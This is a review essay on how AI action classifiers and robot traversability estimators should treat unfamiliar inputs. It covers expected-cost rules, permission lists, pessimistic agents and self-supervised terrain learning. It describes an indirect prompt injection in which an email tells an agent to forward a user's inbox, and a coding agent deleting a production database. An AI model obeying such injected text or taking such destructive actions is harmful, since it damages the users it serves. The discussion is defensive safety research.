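# Block, permit or abstain: how AI action classifiers should treat unfamiliar inputs

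## The decision an unfamiliar input forces

An action classifier is a rule or model that decides whether an autonomous system may take a proposed action. Software agents that write code often have one that checks their commands before they run. Off-road robots have them too, usually as an estimate of traversability, meaning whether and how easily the robot can cross a patch of ground. People build both kinds from past cases, and both eventually receive an input that resembles none of those cases. Such an input is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" in machine-learning terms.

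Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes to run `./tools/prune.sh --deep`, a script that came with the project and is unfamiliar to the classifier. The name suggests housekeeping, but the script could delete either temporary files or a year of work. A vehicle that has only driven on grass and gravel faces a similar problem when it reaches a dried-up lake bed, where the crust may carry its weight or may lie over mud. Past experience isn't enough to tell which is true in either case. A decision is still unavoidable, because not running the script and stopping at the edge of the lake are outcomes too.

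### Three answers and two errors

The classifier can block the action, permit it, or abstain. A default-to-unsafe rule blocks anything without positive evidence that it is safe, so the script doesn't run and the vehicle doesn't cross. A hazard-flagging rule permits anything that doesn't match a known hazard. Neither the script nor the crust matches one, so the script runs and the vehicle crosses. A classifier that abstains leaves the decision to a reviewer, which may be a person or a stronger model.

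Working systems mix these responses. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness (the software that carries out a model's commands) that permits a short list of read-only commands and abstains on all others, sending them to the user for approval.

After a block, or while a case waits for review, the system needs a fallback, which is something else it can do. The vehicle can stop or look for a way round the lake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent receives the reason for the refusal and can try a safer command. A good fallback may limit the delay to a few seconds when a block could otherwise end the task.

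The classifier can make two kinds of error. A missed harm is a dangerous action that it lets through, and the miss rate (often called the false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. A false block is a harmless action that it stops, and the false-block rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it stops. A missed harm can be very damaging. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage after one mistaken deletion.

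A classifier can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false-block rate of zero by permitting everything, so neither rate means much alone. The miss rate is a share of dangerous actions and the false-block rate is a share of harmless ones, so when danger is rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. If 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, a classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% permits 10 dangerous actions and blocks the other 90, along with 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes.

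Abstention adds a third quantity, coverage, the share of inputs on which the classifier decides without a reviewer. A classifier can always make fewer errors by deciding less often, but the overall error rate then depends more on the reviewer. Human reviewers are prone to approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts and, over time, stop paying close attention to what they approve.

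### The expected-cost rule

Decision theory has a standard way to weigh the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the action does harm, *C* the cost of the harm, and *V* the value of acting. Permit the action when

*p* × *C* < *V*, or equivalently *p* < *V* / *C*.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, using the probabilities for the case at hand. Under this rule, it can be right to refuse an action that is probably fine. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a card payment gains 2% of the amount if the payment is genuine and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds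 about 3.8%, even though the payment is still about 96% likely to be genuine.

The short form of the rule uses a block as its baseline, with a value of zero. Elkan warns that people often contradict themselves by measuring different costs from different baselines. The rule already includes the value lost through a false block, as *V*, so counting that loss against blocking as well would count it twice. Blocking may also do other harm. The bank annoys its customer, and a vehicle that halts halfway across a river faces a new danger. If *B* stands for this harm, the condition for permitting becomes *p* × *C* < *V* + *B*, and a large enough *B* changes the decision from block to permit.

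The same arithmetic applies to abstention. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained some of their classifiers with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With those rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

### An estimate with nothing behind it

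All of this requires a value for *p*. We can take that value from the record for a familiar action, but an unfamiliar action has no record. A trained model will still produce a number, and that number looks just like the ones based on evidence.

That number may come from a pattern that Kang and colleagues found in neural networks. Across eight datasets of images and text, as inputs moved away from the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards a constant, roughly the best guess possible without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, this constant is the proportion of each label in the training data. Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that its built-in constants largely determine the output.

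They did not test action classifiers, but if the pattern carries over, a classifier's decision about an unfamiliar script could depend on how common dangerous actions were in its training data. Suppose one action in 2,000 in the training data was dangerous. The estimated probability that a never-seen script is dangerous would move towards 0.0005. If the developers had instead balanced the training data so that half the examples were dangerous, the estimate for the same script would move towards 0.5. A threshold of 0.001 would let the script run in the first case and block it in the second.

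The drift can also be useful. With ten equally common classes, any fixed guess under the +1/−4 scheme scores −3.5 on average and abstaining scores 0, so a network that falls back on its constant output will abstain. Kang and colleagues got good results this way. They also found exceptions to the drift, including adversarial inputs designed to fool the network, and they say they cannot yet fully characterize when to rely on it. A robotic vehicle that learns from the ground it has driven over has a further problem because it collects no examples of impassable ground. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (Seo, Sim and Shim, 2023) connects that gap to overconfident predictions.

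### A worked example

If harm counts as a loss of 1,000 and acting as a gain of 1, the rule permits an action only if its probability of harm is below 0.001.

A cautious choice for *p* is the highest value that the record leaves plausible. If an action has run *n* times without harm, and each run independently carried the same probability *p* of harm, the chance of that clean record was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication.

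| Harmless past uses | Observed rate of harm | 95% upper bound | Expected cost at the bound | Verdict at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.3 | Permit |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | Break-even |
| 167 | 0 | 0.018 | 18 | Block |
| 0 | none | 1 | 1,000 | Block |

With no record, the bound is 1, because no rate of harm has been ruled out. The observed rate of harm, by contrast, is a point estimate, and it is zero after one clean run just as it is after 10,000. A classifier that used it would therefore permit the action from the second run onwards. For the first run it would need a number from somewhere else, and the drifting network's 0.0005 would be low enough for the classifier to permit the script.

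Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) that decisions should use all the available knowledge and the whole range of uncertainty, not a worst case such as the upper bound. The numbers in the row with 167 uses come from their medical example, in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The upper bound for the risk is 1.8%, yet the older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. An analyst who starts from that knowledge and updates on the 167 patients arrives at an average risk of 0.022%. With the costs above, 0.022% passes easily, while 1.8% is 18 times too high.

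They are right about the mathematics. Expected cost depends on the average probability, and an upper bound adds a safety margin that the expected-cost rule does not require. But their method needs a prior, a starting belief about the risk, and for an action with no record the risk estimate comes entirely from the prior. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance both put the average risk of a new action at 0.5, so the action is blocked. Under one prior it would be permitted after 500 harmless uses, and under the other after 999, compared with about 3,000 for the upper bound. A prior borrowed from similar actions could allow the new action immediately, but nobody knows whether any past action is similar enough to an unfamiliar one to borrow from.

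Every version of the calculation also assumes that future uses will be like past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, require future inputs to have the same distribution as the recorded ones, "Not merely similar; but identical." In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. That combination never appears in the old records but occasionally occurs in a new setting, and each time the software stops doing its job, however long its clean history. They also require that every failure be detected. Ten thousand "harmless" uses of a command are much weaker evidence of safety if some of them leaked a password and nobody noticed.

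The assumption fails even for ordinary shell commands. `make clean` runs whatever deletion instructions the project's build file contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two workspaces in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`. In one, the build file deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history. A long record of safe runs in workspaces like the first is no evidence that the command is safe in the second.

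Higher stakes also make it harder to collect a long enough record of harmless uses. If the harm is weighted at a million and the benefit of acting is still 1, the upper-bound test requires about three million harmless uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found that software on which lives depend would need an impractical amount of testing. In such settings, the classifier will block almost everything unless it can use evidence of safety beyond a count of past successes.

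### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Some unfamiliar inputs are dangerous and others are safe, and the same is true of familiar inputs, because familiarity depends on the classifier's history while danger depends on what the action would do.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | `git status`, which only reports the state of a project | A forced upload that overwrites a team's shared history |
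| Unfamiliar | `make clean` in a new project whose build file removes only temporary files | `make clean` in a new project whose build file removes the source code |

In the top row, any sensible classifier can use experience to get both cells right. In the bottom row, the two commands are identical on the screen, so a default-to-unsafe rule blocks both, including the harmless one, while a hazard-flagging rule permits both, including the dangerous one. Off-road vehicles face the same problem. *Contrastive Label Disambiguation for Self-Supervised Terrain Traversability Learning in Off-Road Environments* (2023) notes that passable and impassable regions can look very much alike and that terrain comes in countless types. Which rule does less damage depends on how many real cases fall into each of the two lower cells, and on the sizes of *C*, *V* and *B*.

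There are three positions on unfamiliar inputs: block them until there is evidence that they are safe, permit them unless they match a known hazard, or send them to a reviewer. People who hold these positions disagree on four questions. The first is whether a system can tell that an input is unfamiliar, since a special policy for such inputs is useless if they pass unrecognized. The second is whether a clean record, a resemblance to known actions or a trial run is enough evidence of safety. The third is how much false blocks and repeated questions disrupt work and tire reviewers. The fourth is whether refusing to act is itself safe. The rule's value of zero for a block depends on the assumption that it is, but stopping could be unsafe for a vehicle in a river, for example.

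## The case for permitting only actions with evidence of safety

Computer security specialists argued for default-to-unsafe rules decades before coding agents existed. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, published eight principles for designing systems that protect stored information. One principle, which they called fail-safe defaults and credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is that nobody can open a file until a rule gives them permission. The designer has to justify each permission but not each refusal. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the list, illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

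Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument is that mistakes are noticed sooner when rules list who may have access than when they list who may not. In a large system, whoever writes the rules will overlook something. Suppose an administrator forgets the payroll file. If the rules list who may read each file, nobody can read this one, and the payroll clerk complains the same morning, so the mistake lasts only a few hours. If the rules list who may not read it, everybody can, and the mistake could last for years because nobody has a reason to complain.

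Ordinary use is a poor test of protection because ordinary users don't try the routes they shouldn't take. To prove that a system prevents all unauthorized use, a designer would have to show that they had anticipated every threat, and a list of hazards omits any threat they didn't anticipate.

The argument assumes that someone will complain about a mistaken refusal. A clerk will, but a coding agent may try another command instead, as Anthropic's can, and then nobody finds out that the rule was wrong. The argument therefore applies to agents only if someone reads the log of refusals. It also assumes that refusing is safe. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle* that denying access may no longer be enough to keep connected cars and planes safe. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so that a design that breaks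 one gets a careful second look.

### Extending permission to nearby actions

A system that keeps meeting new situations needs a way to add to the actions it permits. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause published in 2015, does this by measurement. It searches for a machine's best settings while trying only those for which there is evidence of safety. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. A setting counts as safe if performance stays above a minimum, and the search starts from a setting that already meets this condition.

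Each setting *x* has an unknown safety value, and the setting is safe if that value is at least a threshold *h*. SafeOpt also assumes, as *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes, that the value is Lipschitz, which means that it changes by no more than some constant *L* for each unit of distance between settings. Because measurements are noisy, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each setting and relies on the lower end, *l*(*x*). Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use this rule for adding a new point *x′*. Some point *x* that is already in the safe set must satisfy

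*l*(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≥ *h*,

where *d* is the distance between the two.

Suppose the lower bound at the known point is 2, *L* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0. The guaranteed value falls by 0.5 with each unit of distance and reaches 0 at distance 4, so the rule certifies every point within distance 4.

The system can now test a point at distance 3, where the guaranteed value is 0.5. If the test raises the lower bound there to 1.5, the rule certifies everything within distance 3 of the new point, and permission extends to distance 6 in that direction. If the lower bound stays at 0.5, the rule certifies only one unit beyond the new point, so permission still ends at distance 4. SafeOpt therefore looks for safe points that could enlarge the safe set if their true value were near the top of the confidence interval. It also considers points that might be the best setting, and from these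 two groups it tests the point with the widest confidence interval.

Unlike a count of past successes, SafeOpt's rule can cover an action with no record, because it specifies how far evidence about one action applies to another. But the rule needs a safe starting point and a value for the constant *L*, and the measurements supply neither. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless without a safe starting point. *L* limits how quickly safety can change between neighbouring points. Without such a limit, testing on one side of a sudden jump can't reveal the danger on the other. Even a moderate error in *L* matters. If the right value in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, the evidence would support permission only up to distance 2, but the rule would have certified actions up to distance 4.

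Distance has a clear meaning for the settings of an aircraft, but it is much harder to define for shell commands. `rm -r logs/*` empties a folder of logs, while `rm -r logs *`, which differs by one character, deletes the folder and nearly everything else in the current directory. A distance based on spelling would therefore make these two commands close neighbours. Measuring distance by effects would separate them, but the system would already need to know the effects it is trying to find out. A safe starting set is easier to find, since commands such as `git status` only read. For coding agents, the mathematics supports a short starting list better than it supports any particular way of extending it.

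### Getting back, and getting stuck

A robot can drive onto safe ground that has no safe way off. Turchetta and colleagues therefore add two conditions to the safety rule. The robot must be able to reach the new position from positions already known to be safe, and to return to them along a route that is safe at every step.

They tested the method in simulation, using elevation data from an area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres. The real rover they had in mind can travel 20 metres before it gets new instructions from Earth, so it can't get guidance on every step. It can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 to leave a margin. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They compared their full method with four simpler ones, running each for 525 rounds or until the rover attempted something unsafe.

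| What the method took into account | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safety, a way back, and which measurements could extend the safe area | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Safety and a way back | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Safety alone | Soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target |
| A way back, without the safety rule | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
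| Neither (random moves) | Attempted an unsafe move |

The second row shows that a merely careful system may learn very little. The full method did better because it deliberately took measurements where they could lead to new permissions. Caution also helped in an earlier Mars simulation, described in Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Ordinary exploration promptly got stuck in a crater, while exploration at a safety level of 0.98 covered more ground. At 1.0, safe exploration was impossible.

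Turchetta and colleagues also prove that if the assumptions hold, then with a high probability that the designer chooses, the robot never visits an unsafe position and still explores the whole region it can safely reach, up to a set accuracy. The Mars runs don't quite test this. A guarantee over many steps makes the robot very conservative, because each step into new ground uses up some of the permitted probability of failure, so the researchers used a fixed confidence margin that aims for safety in each round separately. They also judged safety directly from the confidence intervals, without the distance rule, and had to tune the model to the coarse map. The 80% is therefore a promising result for a relaxed version of the method on one patch of terrain.

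The theorem covers only the safely reachable region. If a band of dangerous ground separates two safe plains, a robot that starts on one will never reach the other, however good the other is. Someone with outside knowledge has to supply a second starting point. A safe region can also shrink. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) study environments where safety changes over time and a robot can end up with no viable action. Their algorithm plans ahead by maximizing the number of safe positions in the worst case. They tested it in two simulations, one with real lunar terrain.

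Off-road robots that learn only from ground they have already driven over can use that ground as their starting set, and they face the same problem of how to expand it. Requiring a system to be able to return to an earlier state also makes sense for software. An agent that edits a file under version control can restore the old version, but it can't recall an email it has sent.

### Treating the unprecedented as unsafe

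A permission list can cover changes to the world instead of actions. In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer could penalize breaking vases but could never list everything else in the room that the robot might ruin. Turner proposes a whitelist, which permits a few kinds of change and penalizes all others.

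The whitelist contains changes from one kind of object to another. A cleaning robot might have permission to turn dirty plates into clean ones. Turning a vase into shards isn't on the list, so the robot loses reward for doing it, even if the designer never thought about vases. This penalty is softer than a block because a large enough reward could outweigh it.

Describing changes this way misses some harms. A robot that puts a book on a shelf where its owner can't reach it has not turned the book into anything else. If the robot is also penalized for unlisted changes regardless of their cause, it has a reason to stop a person from breaking up an old crate. The designer could penalize only the changes the robot causes, but that requires predicting what would have happened without the robot. In *Worrying about the Vase*, Turner expects whitelisting to help with AI safety in the short to medium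 term but doubts that it will hold up for much more capable systems.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a mathematically idealized agent that uses history in place of a written list. The agent holds a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and updates their probabilities as it makes observations. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold β, say 95%. It gives each plan a worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest such value. It defers to a mentor, which may be a person or an already trusted policy, when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every available plan has a worst-case value of zero.

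The main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause anything that has never happened before. For example, suppose nobody has ever deleted a company's database. If the collection of models is rich enough, it includes one that matches the true world exactly until the database is deleted and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the deletion can count against this model, so if β is high enough, it always stays among those the agent considers. Deleting the database then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor. This works without anyone defining deletion or telling the agent that it is bad.

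The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time on its own is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability the agent initially gives the true model and *c* is the starting probability of the zero-reward model as a fraction of *w*. If *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, a β of 99.999% limits the probability to 1%. A β of 95% gives a limit of 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while can help, since the agent may give the true model a much higher probability by the time it takes over.

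The agent can be this pessimistic and still perform well. Cohen and Hutter prove that its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that it calls on the mentor less and less often. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. It can improve on the mentor here because both choices have precedents.

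However, the proof applies to any event that hasn't happened before, whether good or bad. A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing harmless new events as well as disasters, so the mentor has to introduce any useful ones. Once an event has happened, even by accident, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid repeating it. Running the agent also takes far too much computation, except with very simple collections of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its good properties, but they also report Gaskett's 2003 finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

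### Judging an action by the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar pessimism to an action classifier, which they call a guardrail. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the result can be lower than the correct member's estimate. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the true probability.

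Some theories are more plausible than others, so the committee needs a rule for which ones to include. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by their probability given the evidence. They include a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a threshold under any theory on the committee.

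Here is an invented example with four theories about what a script will do.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Estimate of harm | Admitted at α = 0.1 | Admitted at α = 0.05 | Admitted at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes temporary files | 0.60 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compresses old logs | 0.30 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes unused branches | 0.08 | 0.05 | No | Yes | Yes |
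| Deletes anything not backed up | 0.02 | 0.90 | No | No | Yes |
| **Highest admitted estimate** | | | **0.002** | **0.05** | **0.90** |

The guardrail gives an unfamiliar script a high risk estimate if the evidence hasn't yet ruled out a theory under which the script does harm, and it lowers the estimate as evidence against that theory accumulates. It therefore doesn't need a separate test for unfamiliarity.

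The worst-case estimate depends heavily on α, though. Averaging all four theories by their probabilities gives an estimate of about 0.023. At α = 0.1, the worst-case estimate is less than a tenth of that, because it excludes the one theory that predicts a disaster, while the average includes that theory in proportion to its probability. The guarantee requires a much smaller α. To be 95% sure that the true theory is never excluded, a designer has to set α below 0.05 times that theory's initial probability. If that probability was 1%, α must be below 0.0005, and a very implausible theory can then be enough to block an action.

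Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten levers, each described by ten features. The player doesn't know which features raise the payout and learns from each pull. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode and ends the game, to represent a conflict between profit and safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. These results give weak support for preferring the worst case to the average, at least in a game where the player can calculate both.

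The game also shows that a limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per pull. Twenty-five pulls at that risk would give about a 93% chance of at least one explosion. An agent that runs thousands of commands needs a limit per command far below the total risk its owner would accept.

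Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They don't yet know how to limit the resulting overcaution, but suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. They also ask how to correct for errors when a neural network estimates the probabilities, and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors.

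### Permission lists for software agents

A much simpler design already works with current agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools, the functions it uses to send email, read files and so on. The program checks every tool call against a policy, a list of rules that permit or forbid calls according to the tool's name and the details of the request. It applies the forbidding rules first. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and sends the agent a message that explains the refusal and instructs it to try something else.

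A policy wide enough for every task would stop very few attacks, so a language model writes a new one for each request. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice asks. The starting policy permits only a search for that email. The email asks for someone to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read messages and to post. One of the messages it then reads contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, a kind of attack known as indirect prompt injection. No rule permits the agent to send email, so the program blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

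The list of permitted actions is most vulnerable when it grows, because honest and malicious reasons for adding permissions arrive through the same channel. Progent uses a solver that can prove whether a proposed policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If it permits no new calls, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval first, even if it also removes a dozen other permissions. The owner can have a person decide, or can set the program to accept or refuse all such changes. On one set of tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

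Those tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% there, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at the users' own tasks on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, the starting policy without any updates cut the share to 2.5%.

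These effects are large, and they don't depend on an alert user. In the main tests, the researchers had the program accept every request for new permissions, to imitate someone who approves without thinking. The formal guarantee only prevents permissions from expanding without approval, so it did not contribute to the result. The protection came from blocking by default and from the quality of the policies that the language model wrote. In the AgentDojo tests, the researchers also permitted a hand-picked set of harmless read-only tools throughout.

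*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. The paper adds that malicious text in a tool's output could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses that second objection only if the approver reads the request and is willing to refuse it.

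Progent also differs from a default-to-unsafe rule because its policies permit calls that a task needs, and a needed call can still be dangerous. If the user asks an agent to rebuild a project, a sensible policy will permit `make clean && make`, even if the build file deletes the source code. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires, such as one that tricks an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options. It also doesn't cover attacks on the text that an agent writes.

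Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that mistakes come to light does not apply to permissions that are too broad. Unlike a missing permission, an excessive one causes no refusal for users to complain about, so it can go unnoticed for as long as a missing entry on a list of hazards. Users who keep running into refusals will ask for wider permissions, and hardly anyone asks for narrower ones, so a list that starts out strict is likely to loosen unless someone regularly removes permissions that are no longer needed.

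## Robots that learn safe ground from where they have driven

Off-road robotics has the most developed working form of the default-to-unsafe rule, and nobody has to list the permitted terrain by hand. A person drives the robot over some terrain, software marks the ground it crossed as safe, and a neural network learns to recognize similar ground. The robot avoids the rest. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the labels come from the robot's own driving rather than from outlines people draw on photographs.

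Labels made from a vehicle's own driving also reflect what that vehicle can handle. In *ScaTE*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to train separate networks for a compact car, an SUV and a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. The six-wheeler then drove over rough bumps that the other two went round. A person labelling photographs would have had to know what each vehicle could withstand.

### Turning a track into labels

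A camera on a vehicle photographs the ground ahead, and a few seconds later the vehicle has driven over some of that ground. Schmid, Atha and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain*, used this later driving to label pictures from a Polaris RZR, a four-wheeled off-road vehicle. Their software works out the vehicle's path, finds where the front wheels touched the ground in the four seconds after each picture, and projects those points back into the picture. At 30 km/h this gives a strip about 35 metres long. The software labels the pixels in the strip "safe" and leaves the rest unlabelled.

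If a bush stands between the camera and part of the track, the projection alone would label the bush as safe. To prevent this, the software checks each point against a laser scan taken at the same moment as the picture, and drops the point if the laser hit something clearly nearer along the same line of sight.

When Seo and colleagues removed this filter from their 2023 method, which later papers call LORT, its miss rate rose from 4.6% to 8.7% of unsafe pixels. But snow, rain and dust also reflect laser light, and the filter can mistake them for obstacles and discard good labels. When the researchers left out the step that cleans the scans, the false-block rate rose from 8.5% to 25.5%.

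Some systems also grade how well the robot crossed the ground. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) compares the robot's commanded speed with its actual speed. The score is near 1 where the two match and closer to 0 where the robot struggles.

### Why safe examples are not enough

People avoid driving robots into obstacles such as trees, so the driving record contains no examples of impassable ground. It contains a narrow strip of safe ground and a large untried area, much of which may also be safe. This is the positive-only problem, and the two obvious ways to deal with it both fail.

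One is to train on the safe strip alone. Suppose a network *g* turns each patch of ground *x* into a list of numbers, and training pulls the results for safe patches towards a fixed centre *c* by minimizing the average of

‖*g*(*x*) − *c*‖².

The network can reduce this to zero by outputting *c* for every input, including trees, because no training example penalizes that answer. Seo and colleagues saw this collapse when they trained LORT without the undriven pixels, and the network classified every unsafe pixel in the test as safe. In the *ScaTE* tests, two standard methods of this kind classified 50% of points correctly, averaged over safe and unsafe points, which is no better than guessing.

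The other approach is to label all undriven ground unsafe. The network then trains on contradictory labels, because the grass under the wheels is marked safe while identical grass a metre away is marked unsafe. Frey and colleagues tested this approach on data from a hillside, a fir forest and a grassland, and compared it with their full method, which the robot trials below also use. An expert robot operator had labelled the test pictures.

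| Site | All undriven ground counted as unsafe | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Hillside | 65% of pixels correct | 81% |
| Forest | 75% | 82% |
| Grassland | 64% | 78% |

The order reversed when the same networks were scored against the robot's own tracks instead of the expert's labels. The overcautious network got 88%, 90% and 88%, and the full method got 79%, 85% and 83%. Labels based on the tracks count good ground as unsafe if the robot never crossed it, so a network that blocks that ground looks accurate. A team that used only these labels would choose the worse classifier and have no way to notice the mistake.

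### Learning where the safe examples lie

One-class classification still uses a centre but prevents the collapse. LORT starts with a network that describes each pixel and its surroundings as a list of numbers. It then passes the list through a normalizing flow, a reversible transformation. Because the flow is reversible, two different inputs can't end up at the same point, and the training score penalizes it for squeezing everything together. A new pixel counts as safe if it scores as similar enough to the safe examples. When the researchers replaced the flow with ordinary network layers, the miss rate rose to 88%.

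LORT also uses the undriven pixels, without guessing which of them are safe. It sorts them into 256 groups by similarity and requires the groups to be equally large, so the network can't put everything into one. Pixels of the same material, such as tree bark or gravel, tend to end up together. The network therefore has to learn to distinguish materials, and bark moves away from the safe centre even though nobody has labelled it dangerous. LORT also trains the network to recognize two altered copies of one picture as the same scene.

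Seo and colleagues collected about 20,000 images on paved and unpaved routes, in snow, in rain and at night, and had an expert label 300 test images for each of the five conditions. LORT missed 4.6% of the unsafe pixels and blocked 8.5% of the safe ones, compared with 5.7% and 7.7% for a network trained on human labels from three datasets. Human labels had a clearer advantage on RELLIS-3D, a public off-road dataset. LORT missed 14.7% of the unsafe pixels there and blocked 14.9% of the safe ones, compared with 7.0% and 5.8% for a network trained on that dataset's own labels. But human labels helped only when they came from similar terrain. A network trained on labelled road scenes from KITTI, another public dataset, missed 62% of the unsafe pixels in RELLIS-3D.

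These rates are somewhat better than they would be in the field, because the researchers set each method's threshold where it gave the best balance on the labelled test images, and a robot in the field has no such labels. They also trained LORT on drives in the same conditions as the test. The results usefully show that a robot can learn which snowy ground is safe by driving in snow, but they are little guide to how a robot would perform when it first meets snow.

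### Redrawing safe ground

Schmid and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few hundred numbers and then redraws the picture from them. They train it to redraw safe ground only. Let *m* be 1 for pixels inside the vehicle's track and 0 elsewhere. Training minimizes the average over the whole picture of

*m* × (redrawn pixel − original pixel)².

Training does not penalise errors outside the track, so the network does not learn to redraw bushes. Suppose it redraws a gravel pixel of brightness 0.50 as 0.45, and a dark leaf pixel of brightness 0.20 also as 0.45, because it was trained only on gravel. The squared errors are 0.0025 for the gravel and 0.0625 for the leaf, so a threshold between them permits the gravel and blocks the leaf.

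The researchers collected 2,000 images in the Arroyo Seco, a dry riverbed near Pasadena, California, and 2,000 in the Mojave Desert. They tested whether the redrawing error separated bare ground from vegetation in images that people had labelled. One network trained on the Mojave images rated 85% of the ground in the Arroyo as low-risk and 81% of the vegetation as high-risk. In the Mojave, the figures were lower, at 67% and 77%.

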